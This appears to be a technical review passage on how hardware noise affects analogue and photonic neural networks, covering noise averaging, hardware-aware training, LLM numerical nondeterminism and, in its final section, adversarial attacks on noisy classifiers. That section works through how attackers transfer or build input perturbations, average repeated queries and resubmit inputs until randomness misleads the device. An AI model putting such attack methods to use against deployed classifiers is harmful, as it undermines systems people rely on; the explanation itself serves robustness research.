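Chips without optical amplifiers have fewer sources of noise. According to *Analog Programmable-Photonic Information* (2025), laser noise and the detector's shot and thermal noise dominate in these circuits, and in simulation the noise from phase shifters was negligible by comparison.

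### How noise changes a decision

Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m when there is no noise. The device measures a lead of m + n, where n is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The classifier gets the image wrong if n is below −m. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of this is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, the chance is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

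Here σ is the noise on the difference between two scores. If each score has independent noise of 0.35, the difference has noise of 0.35·√2, or about 0.5. Noise that the scores share does less harm. If a laser dims by 2%, the scores 7 and 2 become 6.86 and 1.96, and A still leads by 4.9. A constant that the readout adds to both scores does not change the lead.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from images with small leads. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, 100 of them with a lead equal to σ and the rest with leads above 4σ. Noise makes about 16 of those 100 wrong and almost none of the others. If the right class trails by σ in 50 of the misclassified images, noise also corrects about 8 of them. Accuracy then falls by only about 0.8 percentage points, although about 24 answers have changed.

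### Averaging repeated reads

If a device repeats a computation k times with independent noise and averages the results, the standard deviation of the noise falls from σ to σ/√k. Averaging four results halves it, which lowers the chance of a flip in the first example from 2.3% to Φ(−4), or about 0.003%.

| Lead divided by noise | One read | Four reads | Sixteen reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
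| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

Averaging reduces the savings that justify analogue hardware. Engineers can repeat the reads one after another, which takes k times as long, or store the same weight in k devices, which takes k times the area. Either way, the energy per multiplication rises in proportion to k, as *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) describes. Each halving of the noise adds about one bit of precision and takes four times the energy, so three extra bits take 64 times as much.

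Averaging repeated reads does not correct fixed errors. Suppose a wrongly programmed weight turns a lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.2, with σ still at 0.5. A single read is wrong 66% of the time, the average of four reads is wrong 79% of the time, and the average of a hundred is almost always wrong, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes corrected the mistake.

Slow noise falls between these two cases. A trapped electron may stay in place for a second, and then four reads within a microsecond all contain the same error. If the errors of any two reads have a correlation of ρ, the noise of the average is

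σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the noise in different reads has a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging four reads reduces the chance of a flip from 2.3% to 0.6%, and more reads cannot bring it below 0.2%. Spacing the reads further apart would help, but it would slow the classifier.

Both kinds of error can occur in one device, as in the photonic processor that Meyer and colleagues tested. Averaging four readings cut its output error from 19.4% to 10.9%, whereas fully independent noise would have fallen to 9.7%. If the squares of the two errors add, these measurements imply a random part of about 18.5% and a fixed or slow part of about 5.7%, which would remain after any number of readings.

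### How noise travels through a network

Noise in an early layer passes through every later layer before reaching the output. Suppose each of N neurons has independent noise with variance v. Each weighted sum in the next layer then has a noise variance of v·N·η, where η is the average squared weight. The activation function (the nonlinear step after each sum) multiplies this variance by the square of its slope at that point.

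The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), suppresses noise well where it is flat. An input error of ±0.5 changes the output by less than 0.01 when the input is 5, but by 0.12 when the input is 0. Brunner and colleagues compare this to the way digital circuits restore their signals, because steep S-shaped functions push values towards one of two levels. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a slope of 1 for every active neuron, so it passes on all of the neuron's noise.

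A wide layer can average noise out when several neurons carry the same information. If 100 neurons each hold the value 1 with independent noise of 0.5, their average has noise of only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an average of four. Neurons in trained networks are seldom exact copies, so the real benefit is smaller. Noise that all the neurons share, such as laser flicker, doesn't average out. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) proposes, among other remedies, a "ghost neuron" that receives no input but picks up the shared noise, so that the next layer can subtract it.

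Noise doesn't necessarily accumulate without limit as networks get deeper. If every layer adds a variance of s and multiplies the incoming variance by g, the total settles at s/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. With g = 0.5, it never exceeds 2s. In a mathematical analysis, *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021), Semenova, Larger and Brunner also found that accumulation is generally bounded, and that activation functions with a slope below 1 can suppress it entirely.

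Adding layers can still make a network more sensitive to noise. Calçado and colleagues simulated two small optical networks that predict the drag on a yacht's hull. The two-layer network explained 98.6% of the variation in the data and the one-layer network 92.1%. When the noise power rose to a quarter of the signal power, the two-layer network explained only about 82%, while the one-layer network explained about 86%.

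### Depth, width and the point where noise enters

Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, simulated networks that classify handwritten digits using sigmoid neurons. They trained each network without noise, then added noise to one hidden layer at a time and averaged ten runs. They compared additive noise with multiplicative noise, which grows with the signal. They also compared noise that enters before the activation function, like an error in the weighted sum, with noise that enters after it, like an error in the neuron's output.

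A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons scored about 94% without noise. Additive noise after the activation function reduced accuracy only slightly up to a standard deviation of about 0.14. At 1.4, which is larger than a sigmoid's whole output range, accuracy fell to 31.6%. With multiplicative noise of the same nominal strength, it fell to 47.8%. The smaller drop makes sense because multiplying the noise by sigmoid outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, shrinks it.

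Accuracy was much higher when the noise entered before the activation function, because the sigmoid then filtered it. Accuracy improved most under additive noise, and multiplicative noise became the more harmful of the two. Multiplicative noise scales with the weighted sums, which can be much larger than 1, so the noise can be large too.

Noise added after the activation function did more harm in an early layer than in a late one. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the later weight matrices, which multiply the noise variance by 13, 17 and 24 in a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. But these factors leave out the sigmoid, whose slope is at most a quarter, so it cuts the variance of small noise at least sixteenfold. With the sigmoid included, noise hardly grows between hidden layers. Another cause may be that an error in one early neuron reaches every neuron in the next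 layer, so the errors there are correlated and later layers can't average them out.

Hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons tolerated more noise than layers of 10, 20 or 30, although the order of the layers' vulnerability stayed the same. Maksimov and colleagues also replaced each noisy neuron with three copies and averaged them, which improved accuracy in every case and almost restored the noise-free result for additive noise that entered before the activation function. They cite a reduction in variance by the square of the number of copies, but averaging independent noise only divides the variance by the number itself, so three copies reduce the standard deviation by 42% rather than the two thirds their formula implies.

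### Measuring how much noise each layer tolerates

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, developed a method that measures the noise tolerance of each layer separately:

1. Add random noise to the output of one layer and leave the others noise-free.
2. Measure accuracy at many noise levels and fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
3. Record the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy is halfway between its maximum and the result of guessing. For a classifier that scores 70% without noise and 10% by guessing, that is the level at which it scores 40%.
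4. Move the noise to the next layer and repeat.

One team ran more than 490,000 simulated experiments. The layers closest to the input and the output were usually the most sensitive to noise. When they trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, without noise and then added noise to all its layers, the midpoint noise level on CIFAR-10 was about 0.2 for both additive and multiplicative noise. Networks trained with noise tolerated several times as much.

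Comparing networks by their midpoints for additive noise can be misleading, because a network can tolerate more noise just by having larger signals. The comparison is fairer between networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales each signal to a standard spread.

Engineers can use the results to decide which layers to run more than once. Borras and colleagues first ran every layer twice and averaged the outputs. They then divided the same total number of runs among the layers in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is a layer's midpoint. This division gives the least total noise if the effects of noise in different layers add as squares and all layers use the same resources per run. The table shows simulated accuracy under strong additive noise, without retraining.

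| Task and network | Batch normalisation | Every layer run twice | More runs for sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | yes | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | no | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | yes | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | no | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | yes | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | no | 57.2% | 62.4% |

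The gains are large for digits and modest for CIFAR-10. In the first row, the program ran the first layer six times and several later layers only once. Layers differ in size, so two schedules with the same number of runs may use different amounts of energy.

### Language models

A language model makes a new decision for every token (a word or part of one), so an early error can affect everything that follows. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating text on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips, which computed the models' main weighted sums while digital processors did the rest. An autoregressive model writes from left to right and never revises a token, while a diffusion model starts from a masked text and fills it in over many rounds, leaving uncertain tokens until later. Llama-3, an autoregressive model, solved 74.8% of a set of school maths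 problems on digital hardware and 51.2% on the chips. LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. Doubling its rounds to 512 narrowed the loss to about 3 points but also doubled the time and energy per answer. The diffusion model probably lost less accuracy because it settles uncertain tokens later, not because errors average out over the rounds. The paper's simulations kept the same weight errors throughout each run, and drawing new errors in every round gave no systematic advantage.

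Analogue memory can also hold a model's cache, the stored information about earlier tokens that it uses to predict the next one. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection*, simulated this using noise fitted to measurements of hundreds of chips. The first and most recent tokens were the most sensitive to noise, since models attend to them much more than to those in between. Noise raised the average perplexity of nine models (a measure of how poorly they predict the next token) from 11.06 to 33.91. Keeping the first 8 and latest 120 tokens in digital memory reduced it to 11.95, and averaging repeated reads reduced it to 12.82. In a harder test at a simulated 100 °C, one model solved 42.7% of maths problems without protection, 61.4% with averaging and 80.2% with the selected tokens in digital memory. Averaging added an estimated 30% to energy use, and the digital memory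 added 3%.

### Small differences between digital runs

Digital processors can also give slightly different results from run to run, mostly because they round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.200000003, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.200000018. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the two orders give 0.2002 and 0.2012, a difference of half a percent.

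A single processor usually repeats its additions in the same order, but different models of processor may use different orders, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The order can also change on one machine when it handles several users' requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the group affects how the processor divides up its sums, so a request can give different numbers depending on what else is running. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies these changes in group size as the most common source of numerical noise. Its tests on thousands of answers from OpenAI's models found that differences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions.

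The differences are usually a few units in the last digit that the processor stores, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). For 32-bit numbers, that is a few parts in ten million. An analogue multiplier with an error of 1% is tens of thousands of times less precise. For 32-bit arithmetic, σ in the flip formula is so small that only images whose top two scores agree to about six digits are at risk of changing class.

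Language models are more exposed to random noise because they often use 16-bit numbers and a single changed token can alter the rest of the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs on Nvidia and Huawei processors. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. The function that turns scores into probabilities is flat at both ends, like a sigmoid, so small errors in the scores have little effect there.

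Engineers can remove these differences by making the processor add in the same order every time, though this slows it down. A physical classifier has no equivalent setting, and repeating its reads makes different answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

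## Training a network to tolerate its hardware

Hardware-aware training uses extra energy only once, before the classifier goes into use, while averaging repeated reads uses it on every image. A training program simulates or measures the device's errors while it adjusts the weights, so the final weights still work when the errors are present. Unlike averaging, this can also compensate for fixed errors, as training with random layer shifts did for the printed diffractive networks.

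Engineers use four versions of the idea, which differ mainly in how much they need to know about the device.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Main cost | When the device changes | Tested on real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | typical size of the errors | one retraining for all copies | works while errors stay near the size used in training | yes, with weights on a PCM chip |
| Training through a measured model | detailed response of the device | measurements and slower simulation | needs new measurements | yes, on small optical classifiers |
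| Physics-aware training | a rough model, plus the device itself | the device must process the training data | needs more training on that device | yes, on optical, mechanical and electrical systems |
| Losses aimed at fragile decisions | size of the errors, sometimes for each part of the chip | more computation per training step | similar to noise injection | no, only in simulation |

### Noise injection

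Ordinary training looks for weights W that make the loss L, a measure of the classifier's error on the training images, as small as possible. Noise injection minimises the average loss over random weight errors δ instead:

minimise E[L(W + δ)]

In practice the program draws new errors at every training step. If they are small and independent, with a standard deviation of σ, the average is roughly

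E[L(W + δ)] ≈ L(W) + (σ²/2)·ΣL″

where ΣL″ adds up how sharply the loss curves upwards as each weight moves. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.10 and a total curvature of 40, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 4. With σ = 0.1, their average losses under noise are 0.30 and 0.14. Ordinary training prefers the first set, and noise injection prefers the second, which lies in a flatter minimum.

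Noise injection also favours wide margins. When an image has a small margin, noise that shrinks the margin raises the loss by more than equal noise in the other direction lowers it. This imbalance fades as the margin grows, so training can lower the average loss by widening small margins.

Training can increase the lead relative to the noise by making the weights more even in size. Doubling every weight doesn't help, because the errors in a crossbar grow with the largest weight. In the two-class example, the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 4) give A a lead of 5. If each weight has an error of 3.8% of the largest weight, the noise in the lead is 0.48. The rows (2, −1.5) and (−2, 1.5) give the same lead for every input, but their largest weight is 2 instead of 4, so the noise is only 0.24.

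The figure of 3.8% comes from Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, who tested noise injection with a real PCM chip. They started from ResNet-32, a classifier with 361,722 weights that scored 93.87% on CIFAR-10 in digital arithmetic, and retrained it as follows:

1. Measure how far programmed conductances land from their targets. The typical error was 0.94 microsiemens on a range of 25, or 3.8%.
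2. At each training step, add random errors of this relative size to the weights and compute the network's output.
3. Calculate the corrections using the noise-free weights, and apply them to those weights.
4. Clip any weight more than two standard deviations from zero, so that a single outlier can't increase the noise on the whole layer.

Joshi and colleagues then programmed every weight into a pair of PCM devices, read the conductances back and ran the rest of the network in software. Accuracy was 93.75% about 25 seconds after programming, 0.12 percentage points below the digital network. This test covers programming errors, read noise and drift on a real chip, but not wire resistance or converters, because software did the multiplications.

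Noise injection did not protect the network from drift. Without correction, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. A single scale factor per layer kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day, and recalculating the normalisation averages kept it above 93.5%.

In simulations of the same chip, training with 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, although 4 bits is roughly the precision of the devices. Unlike PCM errors, rounding errors are predictable, so tolerance of one doesn't guarantee tolerance of the other. On ImageNet, a simulated ResNet-34 scored 71.6% after training with injected noise, about 6 points more than after ordinary or 4-bit training. A fairly broad range of noise levels around 3.8% gave similar results.

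Joshi and colleagues also noticed that retraining mainly changed the normalisation parameters and left the weights close to their original values. Part of the benefit may therefore come from rescaling the signals rather than from moving to a flatter minimum.

### Eleven networks on a simulated crossbar

Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, extended the method to 11 networks and more types of hardware error. Their simulated PCM crossbar has programming errors, drift, read noise, wire resistance, 8-bit converters and output noise. Its multiplications have a typical error of 15%, about the same as 4-bit arithmetic.

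Their training draws weight errors from the distribution measured on PCM devices, in which the error depends on the conductance, and gradually increases the strength of the errors. It also learns the best input range for each array and a scale factor for each output. It uses no measurements of individual chips, so one trained network can serve a family of chips. The table gives simulated error rates in percent for six of the 11 networks.

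| Network and task | Digital | Ordinary training, after 1 hour | Hardware-aware, after 1 hour | Hardware-aware, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.80 | 11.68 | 7.08 | 8.36 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.00 | 26.02 | 20.03 | 21.31 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.87 | 32.51 | 24.82 | 27.16 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.57 | 47.38 | 28.22 | 36.09 |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | 11.80 | 28.16 | 12.36 | 13.28 |
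| LSTM, text prediction | 72.90 | 73.16 | 72.94 | 73.04 |

After an hour, five of the 11 networks had lost less than 1% of the gap between their digital versions' accuracy and that of guessing. Large image classifiers were the hardest to protect, and DenseNet-121 lost the most. Removing the PCM noise from the most sensitive 7% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 2% in ResNet-50 was enough to bring their losses below the same 1% threshold.

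The column for ordinary training is less certain than the others. The table comes from a preprint of February 2023, and in the journal version of August 2023 Rasch and colleagues report different results for the same networks without retraining: 35.59% for DenseNet-121, 36.51% for ResNet-50 and 12.33% for RNN-T. The RNN-T figure is as good as the preprint's result with retraining. The accuracy that retraining seems to recover therefore depends a good deal on the details of the simulation and on how the ordinary weights are loaded.

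Rasch and colleagues' simulations also show that training most needs to include errors from coarse converters and noise at the outputs. When they increased one type of error at a time until the typical multiplication error rose from 15% to 20%, these two did far more harm than weight errors. Unlike weight errors, output noise doesn't shrink when the inputs do. A network trained to tolerate only weight noise, as in Joshi and colleagues' method, may therefore be poorly prepared for a complete chip.

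Qin, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Feedback Training*, point to other weaknesses. Training covers only a limited sample of possible errors, and different samples can push the weights in conflicting directions. When the errors are large, training may fail to converge, or may produce a network with low confidence in its answers. One of their remedies runs each image through the network several more times with stronger noise, then subtracts a small multiple of those outputs from the normal output before calculating the loss. In simulations, they report gains of up to 46.71% over earlier methods. All these methods aim for high average accuracy, but a few chips can still do much worse than the average.

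### When the noise level changes

A network trained for one noise level does best at that level. A device's noise may grow as it warms up or ages, and copies of the same design may differ from the start. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) simulated image classifiers with random noise added to the output of each layer, and tested them at noise levels other than the one used in training.

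One study compared noise injection with two methods that need no knowledge of the noise: training with 4-bit numbers, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches directly for flat minima. Both made LeNet-5 more tolerant of noise than ordinary training did, but neither matched noise injection, so flatness alone doesn't explain the benefit of noise injection. A network tolerates noise inside its layers best when it is trained with that noise.

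Variance-Aware Noisy Training draws a new noise level for every training image:

σ for this image ~ N(α·σ_expected, θ)

Here σ_expected is the noise measured on the device, α shifts the average noise level, and θ is the standard deviation of the levels. In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best α was about 0.45 and the best θ was about 0.4 times the expected noise. With these values and σ_expected = 1, most images get less noise than the device produces, and about one in 12 gets more. The method adds no training time.

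Wang and colleagues scored each network over noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0. They divided the area under its accuracy curve by the area under the best possible curve, which comes from training a separate network for every level. A score of 100% means that one network is as accurate as the separately trained networks, not that it classifies every input correctly.

| Expected noise | Score with fixed noise in training | Score with varying noise in training |
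|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.5 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| 2.1 | 83.7% | 97.0% |

Varying the noise changed accuracy at the expected noise level by −0.4 to +1.0 points, so the wider tolerance reduced accuracy there very little, if at all. On Tiny ImageNet, the reported score rose from 38.5% to 89.9%. The method helped little when the expected noise was below 0.5.

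The range of noise levels used for scoring favours the method. A network built for a noise level of 0.5 is tested at up to six times that level. The method would help much less on a device whose noise varies by only a fifth. The tests also vary only the strength of the noise. If all conductances fall by 30%, the error is systematic, and a network trained on stronger random noise still needs a new scale factor.

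### Training through a measured model

Noise injection treats every error as random, including errors that are the same on each run. If engineers know that a pixel is always 30 degrees off, they can include that error in the simulation so that the network learns to compensate for it. Engineers call a detailed simulation of a particular device a digital twin.

Two optical classifiers described earlier, one with a mirror array and one with liquid-crystal screens, gave evidence on real hardware that this works.

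Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a digital twin of BrainScaleS-2, an analogue chip that adds up electric charge, to avoid sending every training image through the chip, which is slow and ties up scarce hardware. Klein also showed that the result of addition on analogue hardware can depend on the order of the terms. For example, if a circuit can hold at most 10 units of charge, adding 8 and 5 and then subtracting 6 leaves 4, because the circuit cuts off the sum at 10. Subtracting 6 before adding 5 leaves 7. An accurate twin therefore has to add the terms in the same order as the chip.

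Such detail makes simulation slow. To find the voltage losses in the wires exactly, Rasch and colleagues would have had to invert a 512 by 512 matrix for every multiplication. They instead used a short formula that underestimates the loss about fivefold for some inputs. They accepted this error because making the loss more than ten times larger hardly changed their networks' accuracy.

An inaccurate model of the hardware does more damage when the network depends on the part that is wrong. Suppose a device with input x and weight w outputs 0.8·w·x + 0.1, but the digital twin used for training computes w·x. For an input of 2 and a target of 3, training on the twin gives w = 1.5. With that weight, the twin outputs 3 but the device outputs 2.5.

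In a large network, training can also find settings that score well only because of the twin's errors, as happened with the first diffraction program for the liquid-crystal screens. Adding random errors to the measured values during training makes it harder for the network to rely on the twin's errors.

A digital twin of a single device becomes less accurate as the device drifts. Joshi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by modelling the statistics of phase-change memory (PCM) devices, including how they drift, rather than the state of each device. Their model reproduced the accuracy measured over a day, and they used it to predict accuracy over a year.

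### Letting the device compute during training

Physics-aware training runs the network's calculation on the physical device and uses a model of the device only to calculate the slopes. *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to apply backpropagation, the standard method for calculating weight corrections, to physical systems that can't run it. Without a model, engineers could estimate the slopes by changing one weight at a time and measuring the output, but ResNet-32 would then need more than 361,000 measurements for each update.

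One update for the device in the last example, starting from w = 1, works like this:

1. The device processes the input of 2 and produces 1.7.
2. A computer compares this with the target of 3 and finds an error of −1.3.
3. The model supplies the slope. According to its formula, w·x, the output rises by 2 when w rises by 1. The true figure is 1.6.
4. The computer multiplies the error by the slope, which gives −2.6. With a step size of 0.1, it raises w from 1 to 1.26.
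5. The device processes the input again and produces 2.12, so the error has shrunk to −0.88.

Further updates bring w to about 1.81, where the device produces 3. The model is still wrong, but training computes the error from the device's real output, so it stops only when that output is right. A slope that is too large or too small changes the speed of learning, while one with the wrong sign would move the weight away from the answer. With many weights, small steps improve the device as long as the model's correction points less than 90 degrees away from the true one.

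In a network with several layers, the device also supplies the intermediate results, so the model's errors don't build up from layer to layer. Each pass includes the device's random noise, so the network trains on the right kind and amount of noise without anyone having to describe it.

An earlier version of the work, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright and Onodera, 2021), reports demonstrations on three real devices, one optical, one mechanical and one electrical. These show that the method doesn't depend on one kind of hardware.

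The main drawback is the time training takes on the device. Wang and colleagues trained their simulated networks for 400 passes through the data, which for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means 20 million presentations. A screen that displays 60 images a second would need almost four days to show them. The resulting weights also fit only one device in its present state, so another copy needs its own training, although it could start from the first copy's weights. Rasch and colleagues consider preparing every chip separately too slow and expensive for widespread use. They suggest that it could follow general hardware-aware training, so that only the remaining errors would need correcting on the chip.

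### Protecting the decisions that noise would flip

Noise injection treats all parts of the calculation alike, although many errors change nothing important. Two studies from 2026 focus the training on attention. In this step, for each token (a piece of text or an image), a transformer scores every other token, and the token gets most of its information from those with the highest scores. If noise changes which score is highest, the token can get the wrong information, and the error affects every later layer.

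Chen, Najafi and colleagues worked on the microring hardware described earlier. In their noise model, fabrication errors and heat multiply each weight by a random factor near 1, and laser fluctuations do the same to each input. From measurements of the ring banks, they estimate the variance v of each attention score. It grows with the strength of the signals passing through each bank and with that bank's noise. If the best score leads a rival by m, the chance that noise reverses them is

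Φ(−m/√(v₁ + v₂))

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two scores. This is the flip formula from the last section, applied inside the network.

One chance-constrained training method adds a penalty whenever the correct class's lead over another class, divided by the standard deviation of the noise on that lead, is below a chosen threshold. If the two classes' scores have independent noise with variances of 0.04 and 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.3. With a threshold of 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence, a lead of 0.6 is twice the standard deviation and adds no penalty, while a lead of 0.3 equals it and adds 0.645. The confidence level starts at 80% and rises to 95% during training.

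A second change corrects the transformer's normalisation, which divides signals by their standard deviation. Noise increases the standard deviation, so the network shrinks its signals too much. If the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise adds 0.44, the network divides by 1.2 instead of 1. Chen, Najafi and colleagues subtract the expected noise variance from the total variance before the network divides.

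The table shows the average accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Without errors it scored 97.91%.

| Relative weight error from fabrication | No retraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained training and corrected normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.25% | 97.31% | 97.55% |
| 0.10 | 96.78% | 96.87% | 97.48% |
| 0.20 | 93.75% | 96.32% | 96.51% |
| 0.40 | 50.70% | 90.78% | 91.40% |

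Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the accuracy recovered at high noise, and the new method adds only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. At errors of 0.05 to 0.10, the range expected after trimming, there is little accuracy to recover. On Tiny ImageNet, the new method raised the accuracy of a larger transformer from 84.84% to 85.24% at an error of 0.10 and from 65.89% to 79.50% at 0.40, but there is no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning for this model. Chen, Najafi and colleagues describe some experiments as hardware-in-the-loop, but these accuracy figures come from noise added in software.

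For fixed errors, such as those from fabrication, the guarantee applies across chips, so a 5% chance of reversal means that about 5% of chips reverse the two scores every time, while the others rarely do.

*ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027; released October 2026) trains a noisy transformer to keep the attention pattern of its noise-free copy. The loss combines the usual classification error with the differences between the two copies' final answers and between their attention patterns. In simulations of a small 12-block vision transformer, noise distorted attention most in the last four blocks. The table gives simulated accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over 30 draws of the noise. The noise is relative to each stored bit of a weight.

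| Noise | No retraining | Noise injection | Noise injection, matching final answers | Also matching attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.28% | 84.98% | 87.20% | 87.62% |
| 0.10 | 64.34% | 79.23% | 82.69% | 83.95% |
| 0.15 | 10.06% | 71.52% | 74.99% | 78.66% |
| 0.20 | 2.09% | 58.86% | 62.45% | 70.14% |

At the lowest noise level, plain noise injection did worse than no retraining. Matching attention added little at that level but almost 8 points at the highest. It also helped when the noise in use differed from the noise in training. With attention matching, a network trained at a noise level of 0.20 and run without noise scored 79.29%, compared with 69.59% after plain noise injection.

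Matching every attention pattern made training take 83% longer than plain noise injection. Matching only the last four blocks reduced the extra time to 41% but lowered average accuracy by 0.41 points. The final network runs at the same speed as before.

The gains for language models were large but did not make the models usable. With noise of 0.20, matching attention cut the perplexity of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from 7,682 to 1,813, which is still about the same as choosing at random among 1,800 equally likely tokens.

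## How hardware error changes an adversarial attack

Hardware-aware training prepares a classifier for accidental errors, whereas an attacker looks for the input change that does the most harm. Finding that change takes some knowledge of the network's weights, and the weights on a physical device differ from those in the weight file. An attack built on a digital copy and transferred to the device may therefore push some inputs in a direction that doesn't mislead it.

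### Fixed errors in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has three inputs and chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. This sum is the correct class's lead, so the classifier is wrong when the sum is negative. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε does the most damage by lowering every input with a positive weight by ε and raising every input with a negative weight by ε, which reduces the lead by ε Σ|wᵢ|.

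If the weight file contains w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), the attack lowers x₁, raises x₂ and lowers x₃, and the lead of the digital copy falls by 1.00ε. Suppose the device actually holds w′ = (0.55, −0.25, −0.1). The same attack lowers its lead by

ε Σ sign(wᵢ)w′ᵢ = (0.55 + 0.25 − 0.1)ε = 0.70ε

An attacker who knew w′ would raise x₃ instead and lower the lead by

ε Σ|w′ᵢ| = (0.55 + 0.25 + 0.1)ε = 0.90ε

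The whole difference comes from the third weight, because it changed sign. Errors in the other two weights change how much each push achieves but not the best direction to push, so not knowing them doesn't weaken the attack. Small weights change sign most easily, and pushing their inputs the wrong way weakens the attack only slightly. If weights and errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, and r is the typical error divided by the typical weight, a transferred attack keeps a share of 1/√(1 + r²) of the effect of an attack built for the device. That is 89% when the errors are half as large as the weights and 71% when they are equally large.

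A weaker transferred attack doesn't mean that the device is harder to fool. The smallest ε that changes the answer is the lead divided by the drop per unit of ε:

| Input | Digital copy | Device, transferred attack | Device, attack built for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

For the input (1, 1, 1), the device is easier to fool than the digital copy, even with the transferred attack, because the weight errors cut its lead from 0.4 to 0.2. For (1, 1, 0), the device is slightly harder to fool. In both rows, a test that used only the transferred attack would overestimate the device's robustness.

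Fixed errors can make devices slightly more vulnerable on average. An attacker gains nothing from an input whose weight is exactly zero, but if the device stores that weight as 0.1 or −0.1, the attacker gains 0.1ε in either case. Drift that shrinks every weight by the same factor makes no difference to this classifier, because the lead and the attack's effect shrink by that factor too.

In a deep network, the best attack direction depends on all the layers and changes as the input changes, so no formula this simple applies. An attack still transfers well when most of the important inputs should move in the same direction on the device as on the digital copy.

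### Averaging out random noise

Random noise hampers attackers who have to measure the device. Suppose an attacker can only submit inputs and read the lead, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. To find out which way to push x₁, they read the lead, raise x₁ by 0.1 and read the lead again. The true change is 0.055, but the noise on the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.07, so they get the direction right only 78% of the time. For x₃, where the true change is −0.01, they get it right only 56% of the time.

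Repeating each reading and averaging the results solves the problem:

| Readings averaged at each setting | Average fall in the lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39ε |
| 4 | 0.64ε |
| 16 | 0.80ε |
| 64 | 0.87ε |
| Exact knowledge of w′ | 0.90ε |

With 16 readings per setting, the attack is already stronger than the transferred one. It takes 96 queries, because each of the three inputs is read 16 times at each of two settings. Measuring the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time in this way would take about 98,000 queries, so practical query attacks change many numbers at once.

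Noise can also help an attacker, who can submit the same altered image repeatedly until the device misclassifies it. If the device classifies the image correctly with probability p on each run, and the noise is independent between runs, it gets all N runs right with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.9 and ten runs, that is 35%, so the attacker succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that a classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time. A device whose only errors are fixed also gives the same answer every time.

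### Gradient masking

Attackers who know the weights normally calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of measuring it. Some defences make this gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes: the calculation contains steps with no useful gradient, the gradient is random, or a very long calculation makes it vanish or explode.

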